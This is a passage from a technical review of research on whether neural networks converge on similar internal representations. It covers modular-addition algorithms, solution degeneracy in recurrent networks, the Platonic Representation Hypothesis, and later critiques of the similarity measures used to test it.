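Which algorithm a network learns can depend on small details. Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the networks and how freely attention could respond to the input, and found that the learned algorithm switched sharply between clock and pizza. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once. Others didn't use circles at all and placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. This variety was a serious problem for the universality hypothesis because it appeared on a task as simple as clock arithmetic.

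### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number must be 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second means it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

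According to McCracken and colleagues, neurons give approximate clues of this kind. As the input goes from 0 to n − 1, a typical neuron's response follows a regular wave. If n is 66 and the wave has 11 peaks, the peaks are exactly six apart, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6. If n is 67, the peaks are slightly more than six apart. The neuron still responds almost as strongly to 6 and 12 as to 0 (at 99.6% and 98.2% of the maximum), but the match gets worse with each step. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers that match approximately in this way an approximate coset.

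Each neuron combines a wave for the first input with one for the second, and raises the scores of a matching group of answers. Neurons whose waves have a different number of peaks raise the scores of other groups, and the correct answer is the only one in all of these groups. The network needs only a few kinds of wave to do this. A theorem in the paper shows that for n = 59, five randomly chosen kinds are enough to give a 90% chance that the correct answer beats every other by at least a tenth of the maximum score. For n = 59,000, eleven are enough.

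The team trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers, on many values of n. The number of kinds of wave grew with the logarithm of n, in line with the theorem. Replacing the neurons' responses with fitted waves generally preserved the networks' accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated kind of wave. When n was 66, the networks tended to use waves that fit into 66 exactly, as one would expect if they were approximating the theorem.

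One-layer networks whose inputs have no learned positions use every possible kind of wave, about n/2 of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or learned positions reduces the number so much. They conjecture that the same idea covers a large family of related tasks, but the evidence so far comes from two extremes of that family, modular addition and combining permutations.

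Their definition of an approximate coset is also so permissive that even the full set of numbers qualifies, because it sets no useful limit on the number of steps from the peak. They acknowledge in their proof that any neuron with a wave-like response satisfies their main theorem about these groups. The claim that all the networks share an algorithm therefore rests mostly on the experiments, which show that the neurons do respond in waves and that the number of kinds grows as predicted.

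Whether clock and pizza count as the same solution depends on the level of description:

| What one compares | Clock and pizza |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Same |
| Placement of the numbers | Same (circles) |
| Steps for combining two numbers | Different |
| Scores given to the answers | Different |
| General strategy of combining approximate clues | Same, according to McCracken and colleagues |

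McCracken and colleagues note that programmers treat a search method as one algorithm whether the code stores its data in a linked list or a queue. But a description can always be made vague enough to fit both networks. For example, "it adds numbers on a clock" fits both, but it would also fit a network that had memorised every answer. A shared description is informative only if it predicts something beyond correct answers. The one McCracken and colleagues propose also predicts how many kinds of wave a network will need.

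The coarser description doesn't predict everything, though. When Zhong and colleagues stripped the networks down to a single circle, the pizza network failed completely for inputs certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on that distance. Predicting how a network will fail when part of it breaks requires the finer description, which differs between the two networks.

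### What makes recurrent networks more or less alike

Similar variety appears in recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their hidden activations into the next step. Neuroscientists often use them as models of brain circuits. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained with identical settings reach qualitatively different solutions, which fall into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reported several internal structures for a single task, although one part of the mechanism was largely the same across runs.

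A team at Harvard studied what increases or reduces this variety, which they call solution degeneracy. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks, with 50 different random starts for each condition. There were four tasks:

- remembering the last signal on each of several channels
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
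- producing a wave of a given frequency
- keeping track of a position from speed and direction

They trained all the networks on a given task to about the same loss, then compared their behaviour, dynamics and weights. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as those in training and measured how much their losses varied. To compare dynamics, meaning how the hidden activations change over time, they fitted a rule to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. To compare weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

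They then varied four factors. The table gives the effect of increasing each one.

| Factor | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The team made tasks more complex by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. The networks' dynamics became more alike, which makes sense because a harder task rules out more of the possible ways of solving it. Their weights diverged, probably in part because harder tasks pushed the networks further from their random starting points.

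Feature learning is the degree to which a network changes its internal features during training. In "lazy" learning, the network mostly relies on the random features it started with. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) reports that networks that learned more features developed more similar dynamics, but their performance on longer sequences varied more. The researchers suspect that these networks fitted the training sequences too closely. Their average loss on the longer sequences also rose. Groups with larger losses often have a larger spread too, so the networks may not have failed in more varied ways.

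The team held the strength of feature learning constant to isolate the effect of size. Widening a network otherwise tends to weaken its feature learning, which can make its dynamics less consistent. They also tested two regularisation penalties during training, one that drives many weights to zero and one that forces the weights into a few simple patterns. Both made the networks more alike at every level.

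These results show whether each factor makes the networks more or less alike, but not how alike they are in absolute terms, because the distances between dynamics depend on the settings of the measure. The networks were also tiny, mostly with 128 hidden units, so applying the findings to large language models would be a long extrapolation. The four factors had different effects when the team used SVCCA to compare representations instead of comparing dynamics, so the findings about similarity hold only for the measures in the table.

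When independently trained networks learn the same solution, the task may still allow others. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if a linear formula could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The new networks solved the same tasks in ways that ordinary training doesn't find. Ordinary networks tend to store information by settling into a stable state, whereas these stored it in activity that kept changing. Some outperformed ordinary networks in difficult conditions unlike those they were trained in.

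## Do networks trained on images and on text come to represent the world alike?

Each comparison so far has been between networks trained on the same kind of data. A network trained only on photographs and a language model trained only on text share no training examples, so it would be more surprising if they were alike. Huh and colleagues argue that they are alike and becoming more so. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

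The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the analogy, training data are the shadows, so a photograph of a cat on a sofa and a sentence describing it are two shadows of the same event.

The hypothesis claims that capable networks come to represent things alike, and that what their representations have in common reflects the world behind the data. The second claim could be false even if the first is true. Networks might represent things alike because the people who produce their training data tend to photograph and describe the same things.

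### Three reasons to expect convergence

Each task a network must do well rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. Huh and colleagues therefore expect networks to become more alike as developers train them on more tasks and more varied data. The experiments on recurrent networks support this, since harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike.

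The second reason networks may come to represent the world alike is size. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, two large networks can both learn it, while two small networks may be unable to compute it and learn different substitutes. This argument assumes that such a representation exists and that different objectives favour roughly the same one.

Even two large networks that do the same tasks perfectly could work differently inside, as the network with the elephant-shaped activations showed. Huh and colleagues recognise this problem and appeal to simplicity bias, which they expect to be stronger in larger networks. Their argument depends heavily on this third reason, because the first two mostly limit what a network computes, not how it arranges its activations. Yet in the small networks that Mingard and colleagues trained, simplicity bias still left many different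 functions possible.

### The argument from co-occurrence

To explain what networks might be converging to, Huh and colleagues describe a simplified world of separate events. Each event produces exactly one image and one piece of text, and no two events produce the same image or the same text, so either one is enough to identify the event. Mathematicians call this one-to-one correspondence a bijection.

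The argument applies to contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It judges a pair by multiplying the two representations entry by entry and adding up the products. With enough training, this sum approaches the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), plus a constant:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

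P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each occurring. If two things occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3.

In the simplified world, two images occur together exactly as often as the two matching texts do, so both pairs have the same PMI. Perfectly trained image and text networks would therefore give every pair of events the same similarity, apart from the constant. Adding a constant doesn't change CKA, so the CKA between the two networks would be 1.

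Real captions don't correspond to events one to one. Suppose poodles and wolfhounds are equally common, and that poodles appear near umbrellas ten times as often as chance predicts and wolfhounds twice as often. An image network can learn a PMI of 2.3 for poodles and 0.7 for wolfhounds. If caption writers always call both breeds "dog", a text network can learn only that dogs appear near umbrellas six times as often as chance predicts, a PMI of 1.8, and more training on those captions would not recover the difference between the breeds.

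Huh and colleagues also tested the idea on real colour data. They counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and made a three-dimensional map that put colours with a high PMI close together. They made another map from a language model's representations of sentences about 20 named colours. Both maps roughly matched the way people perceive colours, with similar shades near each other. This illustrates well how text and images can contain the same information, but only the language map involved a trained network, because the image map came from counting pixels.

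Some philosophical critics think the hypothesis is unclear about what representations converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that events in the world are not a representation, so representations can't converge to them. The co-occurrence argument partly answers this, because a network's similarities could match a table of PMI values. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. For example, if a unit responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, we can't tell from correlations whether it represents horses and makes mistakes, or represents "a horse or a cow at dusk". This would be true even if two networks agreed perfectly.

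### Pictures and their captions

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image networks with one another, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each network on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the network reached 80% of the best network's performance. Networks that solved more tasks were more alike. But the comparison can't separate the effect of competence from those of architecture and data, because 60 of the 78 were residual networks trained by contrastive learning, many of them on artificial images, and most of the rest were transformers trained in other ways.

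One comparison of image networks with language models used 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with the pictures given to the image network and their captions to the language model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) measured how many of a picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the image network matched its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. The final result was the highest score across all pairings of layers.

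The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Their agreement with the image networks rose roughly linearly with how well they predicted text. Agreement was also higher for larger and better image networks. It was highest for CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions, and fell when CLIP was fine-tuned to classify photographs. CLIP's high score is unsurprising, since it had learned from text. The agreement of networks such as DINOv2, which learned from images alone, is stronger evidence that training on images and training on text lead to similar representations.

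The highest score was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. That is still well above the score of about 0.01 expected for two unrelated arrangements of 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

The result also depends on choices in the method. They averaged each language model's activations over the whole caption, because using only the last token showed no strong agreement. The trend was also much clearer when measured by overlap between close neighbours than by CKA, whereas the co-occurrence argument predicts agreement about *all* pairs of inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise points out that neighbour overlap is a much weaker kind of agreement than the hypothesis claims. Other papers, including *Back into Plato's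 Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), have questioned the sample size and the correction for chance.

Some good image networks represent the world quite differently from language models. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compares 72 pairs of image and text networks and finds little overlap between the text networks and masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Training a connector between the two networks didn't make up for this. When masked autoencoders were used to search for the picture matching a caption, the right picture ranked first only 11% of the time on average, compared with up to 63% for the best networks.

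### What the hypothesis leaves out

Huh and colleagues list several limits to their hypothesis, one of which is that some information exists in only one modality. A description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two networks' representations match only as far as their inputs share information and their size allows.

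They tested this with photographs that have very detailed captions. A language model shortened the captions to different lengths, and agreement with the image networks was higher for the more detailed versions. This fits the weaker version well. Some of the missing agreement in the Wikipedia experiment may therefore be due to short captions rather than to the networks.

The hypothesis also may not cover every kind of system. Robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet, and a system built only to predict protein shapes may share little with one that only steers a car. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that run well on available chips. These habits could make AI systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

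### Which pictures do networks agree on?

An average over 1,024 pictures can hide large differences between them. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) used the same Wikipedia images and captions to look for the pictures that raise or lower agreement.

The researchers started with four large image networks: a masked autoencoder, DINOv2, CLIP, and a version of CLIP fine-tuned to classify photographs. They aligned each network's cloud of points with a shared average cloud, much as two networks' clouds are aligned to compute the Procrustes distance. For each picture, they measured how far each network's point was from the average. Short distances mean that the networks place the picture similarly relative to the other pictures.

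Language models given the captions agreed more with the image networks on pictures where the image networks also agreed with one another. On Huh and colleagues' neighbour-only version of CKA, some pairings, such as DINOv2 with the language models, scored about twice as high on these pictures as on random ones. Removing the quarter of pictures on which the image networks disagreed most raised their agreement with all 12 language models, and removing the quarter on which they agreed most lowered it.

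How much the image networks disagree depends partly on the picture. When Hosseini and colleagues calculated the disagreement among three of the networks, it predicted how far the fourth would be from the others' average, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.43. These correlations are modest, so much of the disagreement is still specific to particular networks. Hosseini and colleagues leave open what the high-agreement pictures have in common. One possibility is that they show a single obvious subject that any caption would mention. A score such as 0.16 therefore depends on the pictures as well as the two networks, and a different set of pictures could give a noticeably different number.

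### Translating between text models

If two networks arrange the same things in much the same way, it might be possible to translate between them without being told which points correspond. Similarly, we could line up two unlabelled maps of the same country's cities, even if one were rotated, because the cities are unevenly spread and only one rotation makes the maps match.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one list of numbers (its embedding). Its method, vec2vec, learns from a million passages embedded by one model and a million *different* passages embedded by another.

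The translator converts an embedding from either model into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. Its training objective has several parts:

- Other networks try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also return to where it started.
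- Translation should preserve how similar each pair of passages is.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the target model's own embedding nearest to it came from the same passage. Some of the models shared a backbone, the pretrained network they were built on. The table gives the range of results for pairs with different backbones and for translations to or from CLIP's text embeddings.

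| Models | Passages | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different backbones | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Different backbones | Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Different backbones | Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 8,192 | 0–72% |

Without translation, almost no passages were matched correctly across models with different backbones. The 82–100% matched with translation is therefore strong evidence that the models' arrangements are alike. It is stronger evidence than a successful stitch, because a stitching connector learns from matching examples or correct labels, and vec2vec had neither. The translations also preserved meaning. For some pairs of models, a program that reconstructs text from embeddings recovered some information from the translated embeddings of as many as 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

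The results are less impressive for pairs of models with the same backbone. These pairs matched at least 99% of the Wikipedia passages without any translation, probably because both models started from the same weights. On medical records, translation sometimes lowered accuracy, for one such pair from 98% to 54%.

Training was also unreliable. In a test with 15 seeds, only three runs between models with different backbones reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed. Jha and colleagues trained several translators for each pair and reported the best. Reporting the best is a reasonable way to show that a translation exists, since a wrong alignment is unlikely to match 8,192 passages by luck. But the failed runs mean that the shared arrangement is often hard to find.

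Jha and colleagues call their result support for a "strong" Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This version is stronger because it requires that a translation between networks' representations can be learned without paired examples, but narrower because it covers only networks with the same modality and objective. All the models in their main tests receive the same words, so no model has information that the others lack, and the one-to-one correspondence that fails for pictures and captions holds automatically. Success within text therefore doesn't show whether a network trained only on pictures would arrange things in the same way.

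In one image-search experiment, researchers embedded captions with a text-only model called Granite, translated the embeddings into CLIP's space, and looked for the matching image among 5,000. The right image was in the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself and 0.3% by chance. But CLIP had already learned to put images near their captions, so the translation was only from one text space to another. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether image-only and text-only networks agree. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) attempts the harder task of aligning image and text embeddings without paired examples, and finds that success varies with the image network.

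### Networks that predict what happens next

One might expect networks that have to predict how the world changes to converge more strongly than networks trained on static pictures and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with world models, which are networks that predict what will happen after an action. Each model combined an image network with fixed weights and a predictor trained to work out the next state from that network's activations. The predictors shared one design, but the image networks included several sizes of DINOv2, a masked autoencoder, a network trained on images with text (SigLIP) and a residual network. The team trained the models in five simulated environments, with tasks such as navigating a maze and moving a rope.

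They compared each predictor's nearest neighbours with those in a reference model built on the smallest DINOv2. Over ten passes through the data, the predictors built on the masked autoencoder and SigLIP became more like the reference in most environments, but the one built on the residual network did not. The predictors didn't simply inherit this growing similarity from their image networks, because it usually fell at the start of training and then recovered, while the predictors didn't generally become more like their own image networks. However, similarity didn't rise steadily with longer training, and it was partly independent of how well the models planned, which counts somewhat against the idea that ability drives convergence.

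Li and colleagues also stitched the first half of one predictor to the second half of another. Success rates ranged from 90% in the maze, with DINOv2 followed by SigLIP, to zero in a harder environment called Wall, with the masked autoencoder followed by SigLIP. On their own, the masked autoencoder succeeded in 56% of runs in Wall and SigLIP in 86%. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the masked autoencoder's weaker planning. But the same pair in the opposite order succeeded half the time, so weak planning can't be the whole explanation.

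The score for how much ability survived stitching was the stitched model's success rate divided by the product of the two original models' rates. This is generous, because if two models each succeed half the time, a stitched model that succeeds a quarter of the time gets a perfect score. All the models also received images, so the study extends the hypothesis to prediction but not to a new modality.

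### Networks trained on brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. EEG recordings are about as different from photographs and text as any data used to train large networks. Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, compared 14 EEG networks from five families, using recordings of six people watching the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. They measured each network's quality by how well its activations predicted 16 standard properties of the signal, such as its strength in different frequency bands.

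EEG changes gradually, so two networks may both represent neighbouring moments as similar even if their representations have nothing else in common. To correct for this, the team shifted one network's activations in time relative to the other's and subtracted the average score for the mismatched sequences. After this correction, better networks within a family were more like those in other families, by both the nearest-neighbour score and CKA. Larger networks were not consistently better or more alike. The link between quality and similarity may be partly due to how quality was measured, because networks that all encode the same 16 properties will tend to resemble one another for that reason alone.

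Waehner and colleagues then compared the EEG networks with image and video networks that received the programme's pictures, and with language models that received descriptions of its scenes. Better EEG networks had higher CKA with the language models, but this link was weaker and less consistent for the image and video networks. The nearest-neighbour score was not consistently linked to how good the EEG networks were in either comparison. This is nearly the reverse of the finding for pictures and captions, where the nearest-neighbour score showed the clearer trend and CKA showed hardly any. Waehner and colleagues suggest that simple sensory details determine which moments of EEG are close neighbours, while shared meaning affects the broader layout, but they didn't test this. The pattern could also be peculiar to the data, which came from six viewers and one television series.

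## Does the convergence of image and text networks survive stricter measurement?

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence is that the better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of an image network. But better language models tend to be larger, with more layers and more units per layer. If size alone raises similarity scores, this trend could appear even if large networks had no more in common than small ones. Three papers from 2026 test the evidence more strictly and disagree about what is left of it.

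### Scores that size produces by itself

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić describe two ways larger networks get higher similarity scores by chance.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two layers of d units each contain nothing but independent random numbers with a variance of 1, recorded for n inputs. In the formula for CKA, the top line is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. There are d² entries, each with an expected square of n − 1 after centring, so the sum is about d²(n − 1). The bottom line comes to about d(n − 1)(n + d). Dividing one by the other gives

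CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers therefore score about 0.01 if they have 10 units each, 0.5 if they have 1,000 and 0.89 if they have 8,000. For narrow layers, the formula gives roughly d/n, the rate of growth that Gröger and colleagues derive.

This happens because both tables that CKA compares include each input's similarity to itself. In a wide random layer, different inputs are nearly at right angles, so each table has large numbers on its diagonal and numbers near zero elsewhere. The two tables therefore look alike whatever the layers contain. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its chance score stays near zero.

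Width also inflates CKA when two networks have something in common. If their true CKA were 0.25, widening the layers without adding inputs could push the measured value towards 1.

The formula exaggerates the problem for real networks, whose activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the problem remains. When the team compared image networks that differed mainly in width, using the same 1,024 pictures each time, wider pairs had higher chance scores (a correlation of 0.88). Layer width doesn't affect the chance value of the nearest-neighbour score, which is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

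The other source of inflation is depth, because Huh and colleagues reported the highest score across all pairings of layers. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs, while a 12-layer network and an 80-layer one have 960. Each pair's score varies partly by chance, so the highest of 960 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288. The effect grows slowly, at most in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Even so, in a test with random layers, the best CKA was consistently higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

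Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by finding out what the same two networks would score if nothing connected the pictures to the captions. They shuffle the captions, apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest, just as in the real comparison. After hundreds of shuffles, they take as their threshold t the value that only about 5% of the results exceed. If the real score is s, the calibrated score is

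(s − t) / (1 − t),

or zero if s is below t. Suppose a small language model scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.60, and a large one scores 0.76 against a threshold of 0.68. Both have a calibrated score of 0.25, so the large model's advantage came entirely from its size. It matters that the shuffling covers the whole search. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best still inflates the result.

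The team applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks, using Huh's 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA corrected for the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
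| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a much weaker one. All 204 pairs stayed above chance on both kinds of measure, so image and text networks share some of their overall layout. But the evidence that they share more of it as language models improve largely disappeared. This weakens the original argument only to a limited extent, because that argument relied mainly on nearest neighbours.

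Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs close together, and found no agreement after calibration. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two networks with the same distances between items would also have the same neighbours. A comparison of language models with video networks gave similar results, although the trend appeared only with the larger video networks.

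### Ten neighbours in a much larger collection

Koepke and colleagues argue that comparing the ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 items, the nearest 1% of the collection, is too coarse a test of whether two networks share a representation. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have only a few other cars to match, so an image network and a language model will both pick those. In a collection of millions, the two can find different good matches, such as a car photographed from the same angle for the image network and a caption about the same model of car for the language model.

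To test this, the team kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searched for their neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web. For the image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, and the score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

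Having more candidates might reduce agreement between any two networks, so the team ran the same test on pairs of networks with the same modality, using collections of up to a million candidates. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time at every collection size. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed between 35% and 45% of the time. These are easy comparisons because each pair belongs to one family, but agreement between DINOv2 and CLIP also fell far less than agreement between image and text networks. Agreement within a modality fell by half at most, while agreement across modalities fell about fiftyfold.

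Agreement between image and text networks fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, but it rose relative to chance. The first score is about 14 times what chance would give, while the second is thousands of times higher than the chance level of less than one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap of about 1% can't count as convergence. This is a valid objection to the strong hypothesis. But the comparison with chance shows that the networks share a little fine structure, unless the remaining matches are mostly near-duplicate pictures. Koepke and colleagues inspected examples and found that many were near-duplicates.

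When k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the collection, agreement was about the same among a million items (10,000 neighbours) as among 1,024. Among the million items, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 on the nearest 1%, but this trend disappeared when only the nearest ten were compared.

The team also checked several more mundane explanations for the fall in agreement. Agreement still fell with other image and language networks, and when they chose the best layers separately for each collection. It also fell for video and text, and for sound and text, in collections of up to 100,000 items. Since Wikipedia captions are often very short, they had Google's Gemini write new captions of about 500 words for the million pictures. Agreement was higher with these captions, but it still fell as the collection grew.

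### When one picture has many captions

The argument from co-occurrence assumes that each picture has one caption and each caption one picture. In the raw Wikipedia data, 24.6% of pictures have more than one caption and 7.1% of captions belong to more than one picture. Koepke and colleagues studied cases where pictures and captions don't match one to one, using a data set with 12 artificial images for each text prompt and 11 artificial captions for each real photograph.

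Adding images for each prompt lowered the ten-neighbour score from 0.119 to 0.012, and adding captions for each photograph lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA and RSA barely changed, so the networks' overall arrangements of the data were about as similar as before, and the fall came from the way the score works. When a prompt has many images, each image's nearest neighbours are the other images made from that prompt. The prompt itself appears only once among the texts, so its nearest neighbours have to be different prompts, and this mismatch lowers the score.

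Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this result as a fault in the score, not as evidence against convergence. The result also affects how to interpret their test with larger collections. On ImageNet photographs, CKA and RSA again stayed steady as the collection grew, while the score based on a fixed number of neighbours fell. Adding items makes a fixed number of neighbours a finer test, on which image and text networks do badly, but it doesn't make the networks less alike.

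### Newer language models

If convergence continues as language models improve, the trend that Huh and colleagues found should predict how newer models score. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for 19 of the original models and used it to predict the scores of 36 newer ones. They judged the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the newer models' average score, and negative for worse ones.

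On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −0.58 (science questions) and −1.75 (school mathematics). The newer models scored higher on the tests than the line predicted, but their agreement with DINOv2 had levelled off. Additional training for conversation or reasoning doesn't explain this, because the predictions also failed for newer models that had only been pre-trained.

The line did somewhat better when the team measured ability by predicting Wikipedia text (0.49) or by choosing sensible endings to sentences (0.30). These tests are closer to what language models learn in pre-training, and to the measure that Huh and colleagues emphasised. The evidence that agreement increases with better *text prediction* is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases with greater *ability*. But on both tests, the line failed when the team used calibrated CKA or RSA instead of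 nearest neighbours.

One limitation is that only the language networks improved. The image networks were four sizes of DINOv2, and agreement might have kept rising with a better image network. The hypothesis is about both kinds of network becoming more capable, and Koepke and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### How close could two networks get?

A score of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what two good networks would score on the same data. Koepke and colleagues estimated this with the ImageNet photographs, which Gemini again captioned. They compared image networks with one another on the photographs and used the scores as an upper limit on the agreement to expect between an image network and a language model.

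Image and language networks reached 83–92% of this ceiling by CKA but only 51–58% by RSA. The results differ because the two measures weight directions of variation differently. Three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. RSA was 0.75 when the team kept only the top three directions in each network, and fell to 0.55 when they put the others back.

If the other directions were just noise, adding them should also have lowered the similarity score between two image networks, but that score fell by only 0.02. The score between two language models fell by 0.003. These smaller directions therefore match between networks of the same modality but not across modalities. CKA largely misses this difference for the same reason it missed the ten small directions in the made-up eleven-unit layers.

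Koepke and colleagues say that image and language networks share coarse categories but arrange the details within each category differently, which their figures support only partly. When they applied RSA separately within each ImageNet category, the two kinds of network reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all the pictures together. When they replaced each category with its average position, RSA was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. So the two kinds of network arrange categories fairly similarly, and also the pictures inside a category. They differ much more in how they place individual pictures from different categories, such as whether a particular picture of a spaniel is closer to one of a wolf or one of a sofa.

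### Links and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object to the way Gröger and colleagues contrasted the two kinds of measure. The nearest-neighbour score is local and depends only on which items are close, whereas CKA is global and depends on how similar the items are. A difference between the two scores could therefore come from either whether the measure is local or global, or whether it uses distances. Separating these explanations requires a global measure that ignores distances and a local measure that includes them.

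| | Which items are linked | Which items are linked, and how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Nearest-neighbour score | Nearest-neighbour score weighted by distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all the items using the smallest total length of links. To build one, start with every item on its own and go through the pairs from the closest to the furthest. Add a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected, and skip it otherwise. With n items, this always takes n − 1 links. The overlap is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common:

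|T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

The made-up networks with activations (0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21) and (10, 11, 0, 1, 20, 21) show how this works. Both trees link inputs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. The first tree then joins these pairs by linking 2 to 3 and 4 to 5, while the second links 1 to 4 and 2 to 5. Three of the five links in each tree match, so the overlap is 0.6, between these networks' CKA (0.25) and their nearest-neighbour score (1).

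To include distances, You and colleagues give each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling to make them comparable. The weight is 1 if the lengths are equal, and τ sets how strict the test is. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

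They applied these measures to 204 pairs of networks and the same 1,024 pictures and captions, with the same kind of calibration. Without distances, both the local and the global score generally rose with the size of the networks. Across the 204 pairs, the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.968). Adding distances lowered both by similar amounts:

| τ | Share of local score that remains | Share of global score that remains |
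|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

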